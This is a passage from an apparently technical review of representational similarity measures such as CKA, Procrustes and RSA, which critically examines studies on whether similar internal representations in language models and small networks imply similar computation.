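The texts mattered about as much as the measure. Rankings from Winogrande and HumanEval had an average correlation of 0.34. Under Procrustes, GPT-J was about as similar to the other models as they were to each other on Winogrande, but it stood out on HumanEval. Some of this is expected because the models had seen different amounts of code in training.

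One weakness of the study is that it had fewer inputs than dimensions. Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity can therefore find rotations that overfit the inputs, so they may overstate similarity. This could explain some of the disagreement between measures, and a larger set of texts would show how much.

### Choosing and reporting a measure

These results favour choosing a measure to suit the difference being studied, rather than for its popularity. For testing whether two BERT models rely on the same shortcut, neighbour-based measures are a better choice than CKA, since they scored 0.64 on that test and CKA scored 0.38. But the best choice may differ between models. On the same test with SmolLM2, CKA scored higher than Jaccard similarity (0.87 against 0.74).

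Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and explaining what each one captures. It helps to use different kinds of measures. ReSi recommends CKA or distance correlation for language models, but both compare two tables of pairwise relations, and on the BERT sentiment tests they never differed by more than 0.04. Agreement between them would therefore add little evidence beyond what either one provides. CKA and a neighbour-based measure have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be more informative.

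Studies should also report how they prepared the vectors, because the name of a measure may not tell readers which version was used. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same overall size. The version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating BERT models by how random their sentiment labels had been, while the version without scaling scored 0.86.

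A score is also hard to interpret without a point of reference. Athanasiadis and colleagues note that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, unlike the accuracy of a stitched model. Measures without a fixed upper limit have a similar problem, because if every pair of models gets about the same score, the models could all be similar or all be dissimilar. Two points of reference are the score for unrelated inputs and the score for two training runs that differ only in their random start.

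The most convincing check is to run a small version of these tests on the models under study. To learn whether two models rely on different features, a researcher could fine-tune a few copies of one model to rely on a known feature and a few other copies not to rely on it. If the chosen measure can't distinguish the two groups, a high similarity score between the original models is no evidence that they rely on the same features.

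## Whether similar representations mean similar computation

"Similar computation" can mean that two models give the same outputs for the same inputs (the same function), or that they also go through the same steps. For example, two models can check a list for duplicates equally well, even if one sorts the list and the other counts how often each item appears. A similarity score between representations does not directly measure either.

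### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models represent problems similarly but reason about them differently. They gave 16 models 800 problems, 200 each on school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main results come from the 91 pairs formed by 14 of the models, which have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They recorded the vector of each problem's last token, before the model began its answer, and computed ordinary linear CKA.

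CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when Usama and Chang added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. It was larger in four base models, so instruction tuning doesn't explain it. They conclude that models converge most where their reasoning fails, whereas the Platonic representation hypothesis would predict the most agreement where models represent the world well.

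Chance could explain much of these scores. With 201 inputs, unrelated random vectors with 2,048 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.91. The chance baseline for real vectors is lower, but without measuring it, we can't tell how much of the 0.897 is due to chance.

The gap between hard and easy problems is more credible. For random vectors, the difference in group size could account for at most about 0.03 of the 0.067 gap. The models also shared more nearest neighbours on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584), and chance level for that measure is about 0.02.

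But the gap varied by subject. It was 0.110 in science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. Group size could also produce this pattern, because each subject has far fewer problems than the full set. If the vectors varied along 100 equally important directions, unrelated representations would score about 0.76 with 30 problems and 0.50 with 100. Within a subject, whichever group had fewer problems, hard or easy, would then seem to show more agreement. Comparing equal numbers of hard and easy problems within each subject would test this.

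Usama and Chang also think that spreading attention over more of the text makes different models' representations more alike. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48 in magnitude. However, their measure of spread, entropy, can reach higher values in longer texts. Evenly spread attention has an entropy of 3.9 over 50 tokens and 5.3 over 200. Hard problems might be longer, and a correlation would not establish the cause in any case.

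### Early agreement and late disagreement

Usama and Chang separated reading a problem from answering it by training probes to predict from each layer whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA between models was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They take this to mean that models encode problems alike but produce answers differently.

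The split is weak evidence of where a model starts to work out its answer. A probe could predict success by detecting that a problem is hard, or that it belongs to a subject in which the model does badly. The late layers also prepare the next token, so two models could reach the same conclusion and differ there only because one reply begins with "The" and the other with a number. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The result doesn't show that the models reason differently, though their late layers may well differ.

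### Information that models share but may not use

The researchers next trained a probe to predict one model's success and applied it to another model's vectors. It was right 66 percent of the time, which they compare with 55 percent for a probe trained on shuffled labels. A better baseline is to always guess each model's more common result, right or wrong, which would be correct 62.9 percent of the time. The shared information therefore adds about three percentage points. Their description of the method also leaves out a necessary step, because a probe trained on one model can't work on another with a different width and axes unless the vectors are converted first.

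They then removed the information about success from the models' activations, which changed 1.5 percent of answers. This test used the five problems that all 14 models solved, which give at most 70 answers, so 1.5 percent is about one answer. In a larger test on the problems that at least ten models solved, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5 percent of answers changed.

Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it. But a model can solve a problem without representing whether it will succeed, just as a student can solve an equation without predicting their mark. Removing that prediction could therefore leave the answer unchanged even if both models relied on the same representation of the problem. The test would be more informative if it removed information that the answer requires, such as a quantity in a mathematics problem,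 and compared the effect with removing a random direction.

### What untrained models show

The most useful result comes from a control in which models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Chance could explain much of the 0.864, but the untrained models also shared more neighbours than the trained ones (0.592 against 0.435), and the chance level for that measure is about 0.01. Random layers still mix the tokens of the same texts, so problems with similar wording or length can end up close together in any model.

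Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart, but that depends on the layers, because they report scores of 0.944 for the middle layers of trained models, well above 0.864. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that a high score between two models doesn't show they have learned the same way of solving the problems, since untrained models also score high without having learned any. Agreement is also higher on failed problems in two of the four subjects, but the cause is unknown. The claims about late layers and unused information need better tests.

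### Why simple features dominate comparisons

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. A network can compute two features equally well even when one accounts for far more of its activity, and most similarity measures then mainly reflect that one.

Their main example comes from earlier experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), which trained small networks to compute two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new lists, yet the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one only about 5 percent.

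The effect on CKA is large. Suppose two networks compute the same easy feature but different, unrelated hard features, and the easy feature has ten times the variance of the hard one. Ignoring all other activity, their CKA is

10² / (10² + 1²) = 0.99

If they instead share the hard feature and differ in the easy one, it is 1² / (10² + 1²), or about 0.01. In both cases they share one of two features, and both features matter equally to the output.

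The network used the hard feature even though it represented it only faintly. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors of inputs with and without it, then added this difference to the network's vectors or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other, except when the change was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change. Keeping only the top two principal directions preserved the answers about the easy feature but left those about the hard one at chance, so the hard feature was easy to miss.

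The imbalance arises partly because networks usually learn simple features first. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. It also arises because there are several ways to compute a hard feature. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. It can also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate patterns, so the hard feature's variance is spread over directions that differ between networks.

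Features that were common in the training data also had more variance than rare ones. In transformers that labelled sequences of letters, features had more variance near the output if they were simpler or came earlier in the answer. But the bias sometimes reversed, as in one kind of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour more easily. All these networks were trained to output a few chosen features, so the experiments don't show how large the imbalance is in a language model trained to predict text.

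### Misleading comparisons

Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks that had learned different combinations of features. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard feature didn't look very similar to each other. When each network learned several features, networks that computed the same hard features looked less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy features of the same inputs.

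Whether these scores are wrong depends on what "computation" means. They are misleading as a measure of function, because networks with identical outputs score lower than networks with different outputs. But if two networks detect "exactly one" by different steps, a low score may correctly reflect that difference. Networks that use the same steps with different amounts of variance can also score low, and the score alone doesn't show which is the case.

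The extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a simple scheme, the secret key is an odd number, such as 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, one adds a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 404 = 409. Dividing their sum, 1,123, by 101 leaves a remainder of 12, which is even, so the decrypted result is 0. This is correct because 1 + 1 is even. Whoever adds the encrypted numbers has therefore computed whether the sum of the original values is odd, as in the hard feature above, without any visible sign of those values.

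A system that worked this way could carry out any calculation while its representations looked like noise, and two such systems with different keys could look unrelated despite doing the same calculation. Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that neural networks do this. They note that the method is usually too slow to be practical, and that such practical limits may be one reason real networks use simpler representations that often resemble each other.

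They still consider comparisons useful. The networks that computed both features looked similar to those that computed only the easy one because both kinds did compute the easy feature. The mistake is to assume that a comparison captures everything the networks compute. A different measure may not help, since one that ignored variance altogether would give noise as much weight as the features that matter.

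### A proof that function and representation can come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that the separation is possible even in a very simple network. It has two layers and no nonlinear step:

y = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network, the first layer turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes every hidden vector from h to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. RSA and CKA scores stay the same if Q is a rotation, but not if it stretches some directions more than others.

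Q would not affect canonical correlation, but the hidden layer can also carry information about the input that is irrelevant to the task, provided that the second layer discards it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every solution with the lowest possible training error and showed that most allow nearly arbitrary hidden representations. In a network with a task about items in a hierarchy, they arranged the hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Conversely, changing only W₂ gives a network a different function but leaves its hidden representation unchanged.

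The link holds, however, among the solutions that best withstand small random errors in their weights. Suppose a network has one hidden unit whose two weights must multiply to 1. The weights could be 1 and 1, or 10 and 0.1. Each weight multiplies the error in the other, so the variance of the output error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. Solutions with small hidden vectors and small output weights therefore withstand these errors better. Braun and colleagues prove that all the solutions that withstand them best have the same table of dot products, which the training data determine, so two such networks trained on the same task would have a CKA of 1.

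Noise in the inputs has no such effect, because the error it causes depends only on the function W₂W₁, not on how that function is split between the two layers. Good performance on new data has no such effect either, so a developer can't assume that two models that generalise well have similar representations.

The proof doesn't cover nonlinear networks, but Braun and colleagues found that the representations in networks that recognise handwritten digits can also change without changing the output. For example, adding hidden neurons with no outgoing connections has this effect. Most of the altered networks were more sensitive to errors in their weights than the originals. Methods that keep weights small might therefore push ordinary training towards similar representations. This doesn't always happen, since networks trained on the same hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' comparisons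 still had different representations.

### Nearly identical outputs in language models

Earlier work proved a related result about the last layer of language models. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector for that token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text, and their vectors vary in enough directions, then an invertible linear transformation turns one model's final vectors into the other's.

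Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two models both give "Paris" a probability of 99.99 percent after "The capital of France is", but the next most likely token is "London" in one and "banana" in the other. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference between their predictions, is tiny because both alternatives are so unlikely. But the first model's vector for this text is near its vectors for texts about London, while the second model's is near its vectors for texts about fruit. The proof builds pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close but whose final vectors cannot be closely matched by any linear transformation.

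The guarantee does hold under a stricter measure, which uses the logarithms of the probabilities and so also counts differences in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and also had more similar representations. So two language models with the same accuracy, or even the same average loss, may differ in their final layers because of predictions that almost never affect their answers.

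### Similarity and behaviour in pairs of models

Despite these possibilities, similarity scores can predict behaviour. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested all 276 pairings of 23 language models, including each model with itself. They computed CKA on ordinary text and other datasets, averaged it over every pair of layers, and had the models play eight games together.

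Pairs of models played four games that tested cooperation. In one, the first model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the second had to guess the word. The predicted number of correct guesses rose by 66 percent from the least to the most similar pair. More similar pairs also earned more when they could contribute to a shared pot or had to divide a dollar without asking for too much. The effect was small in a number-guessing game that has one best strategy for everyone.

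The other games tested creativity. Two models exchanged ideas, then each wrote a piece, such as a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree. More similar pairs produced less variety. As similarity increased across the observed range, the number of distinct haikus out of ten fell by nearly three. Writing quality showed no clear trend with similarity.

Potter and colleagues found that the results held for versions of CKA that correct for chance, and after controlling for differences in the models' general ability. Similarity also remained a significant predictor after they controlled for model size, shared tokenizers, shared model family and pairings of a model with itself. But the remaining effect on cooperation seems small. The reported coefficient is 0.06, with outcomes measured in standard deviations, so the most similar pairs would do only 0.06 standard deviations better than the least similar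 ones.

The association between similarity and cooperation was strongest in the early third of the layers. Potter and colleagues suggest that models cooperate better when they understand words in similar ways, which would help with one-word hints. This explanation involves similar word understanding more than similar reasoning. The study didn't vary the models' similarity to see whether cooperation changed, so overlap in training data could explain both. The similarity score is useful for choosing which models to combine even if similarity doesn't cause cooperation.

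### Adding interventions to comparisons

A more direct approach is to move information from one model to another and check whether it has the same effect. Stitching does this with whole representations, but a stitched model can succeed by relying on information that the source model does not use. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) limits the test to the information that drives behaviour. It learns a rotation for each model that separates this information from the rest, then swaps only that part between the models.

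Grant tested the method mainly on small models that read some items and then had to write the same number of tokens. If one model has read five items and another two, moving the count from the first to the second should make the second write five tokens. If it does, this shows that both models use that part of the representation in the same way, which a correlation can't show. Grant found that recurrent models trained on different number tasks can encode numbers differently.

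Similarity scores don't reliably predict whether one model's activations will work in another. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) describes a failed attempt to insert one Pythia model's activations into another while the second model answered multi-step questions. The paper notes that this failure is compatible with high CKA similarity between the models.

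Similarity scores can also help to choose where to intervene. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to find the five layers that a system prompt changes most and the five it changes least, then replaces their activations with those from a run without the prompt. If the most-changed layers matter more, replacing their activations should change the output more. This test is not very demanding, because replacing activations with nearly identical ones is bound to have little effect. A fairer control would change the activations in both groups by the same amount.

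Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change in an intervention with the same tools that favour strong features, so they may never test the weak ones. A large change to one feature can also overwhelm others that normally contribute. A successful intervention therefore shows that a shared feature matters, but doesn't rule out that other features matter too.

### Comparing algorithms without identifying them

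In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) combine interventions with similarity scores to test whether two models use the same algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect how it performs the task, then check whether two variants of one model are more similar to each other than to a variant of the other model. If both models use the same algorithm, this should happen about half the time, which gives a final score of 1. If it always happens, the algorithms probably differ, and the score is 0.

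They tested the method on transformers built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the designs sorted the list and two counted its contents. The method distinguished all six algorithms across 100 variants of each design, all at least 96 percent accurate. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 with each other on average, while sorting and counting designs scored 0.01. The models' outputs were almost the same, so the difference in scores came from how the models computed them.

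Their test on real language models used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models solve this task with different sets of components. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but differences in the families' training data and design might also produce these scores. The handmade models are better evidence because Sun and Toneva knew which algorithm each one used. The method also requires researchers to know which parts of a model don't matter for the task, and these are hard to find in a large model.

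### When a score is evidence about computation

A high similarity score is evidence that two models compute something in the same way only if such pairs are more likely to score high than pairs that compute it differently. Suppose 90 percent of model pairs with the same algorithm score above some threshold, but 80 percent of pairs with different algorithms do too. For two models that initially seem equally likely to share an algorithm or not, a score above the threshold raises the probability that they do from 50 to only 53 percent. If only 10 percent of pairs with different algorithms scored that high, the probability would rise to 90 percent.

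A study can estimate the second percentage by including models that receive the same inputs but do something different with them. Untrained models are the simplest choice, and models trained on another task are a harder test. The inputs should also vary in the feature under study but not in simpler properties such as topic and length.

Low similarity scores are evidence of different computation only if models from different training runs that compute the feature in the same way usually score higher. Even then, the models may differ only in something they represent but don't use. To rule that out, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the outputs change as predicted.
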